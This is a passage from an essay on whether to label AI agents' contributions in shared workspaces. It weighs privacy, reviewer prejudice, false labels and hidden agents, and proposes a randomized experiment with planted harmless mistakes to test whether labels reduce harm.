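A label that names an agent's user can expose that person to harassment. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that someone could also use agents' IDs to target particular people for attack. This hardly matters in Ana's folder, because her colleagues already know her, but it matters much more to a volunteer who contributes to public projects under a pseudonym.

Affected people usually don't need the legal name of the person behind the agent, though. Shi and DiFranzo want them to have a way to get a correction, and that can work without the name. A platform could show the public a pseudonym, pass on complaints and reveal the person's identity only when a court orders it.

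Labels could also lead people to reject good work. A maintainer who has read 20 bad pull requests from agents may close the next one unread. If contributors expect this, some will stop adding labels, and those who still label their work honestly will be at a disadvantage. A reviewer may have good reason to run more tests on code that its submitter hasn't read, but this caution becomes prejudice when the reviewer rejects a change they would have accepted from a person who had read and tested it.

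Someone could also add a false label on purpose. A contributor who had deleted a rival's work could add an agent's trailer and call the deletion a software error. A signed credential would be harder to fake than a trailer, though it wouldn't show whether the contributor had told the agent to delete the work.

The hardest objection to labeling is that the people who most need to be identified are the least likely to label their agents. If users who hide their agents cause 40 of every 100 accidents, even perfect labels on everyone else's agents can help with at most 60. Detecting hidden agents can't reliably cover the other 40 while most of the resulting accusations are false.

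Workspaces can narrow this gap by requiring a person to answer for an agent before they let it in, as Wikipedia does with bots. A project can't stop someone from secretly running an agent through an ordinary account, but it can make that a breach of its rules and remove the account's access. Labels would be worth having even if they worked only for honest people like Ana, who didn't mention the agent because she had no reason to.

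### How to test whether labels reduce harm

Counting accidents before and after a workspace adds labels would be weak evidence of whether the labels reduce harm. Labels make agents' accidents easier to recognise, so the number of reported accidents could rise even if the harm fell. The agents may also improve in the meantime.

A large employer could run a better test by keeping a hidden record of every agent's actions for all its teams and randomly choosing what each team could see. Some teams would see that an agent had made a change, some would see which user it was made for, some would see both, and the rest would see neither. The employer would have to run the agents through shared accounts, because otherwise every team would see the user's name.

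Real accidents may be too rare to compare, so the researchers could have agents make harmless planted mistakes, such as deleting a decoy file that the researchers had backed up. They would measure how long the team took to notice, whether it found the right person to ask, and how many hours it spent on the repair. If teams without labels repaired 40 percent of the planted mistakes within a day and teams with both kinds of information repaired 60 percent, researchers would need roughly 100 mistakes in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if outcomes within the same team tended to be similar.

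Prejudice against agents' work could be measured by giving reviewers identical changes, some with an agent's label and some without. If labels saved a team ten hours of repairs each month but made it reject good work that took 15 hours to produce, the labels would do more harm than good. If teams that saw only the user's name repaired mistakes as quickly as teams that also saw the agent's label, the employer could leave out the label and avoid most of the prejudice.
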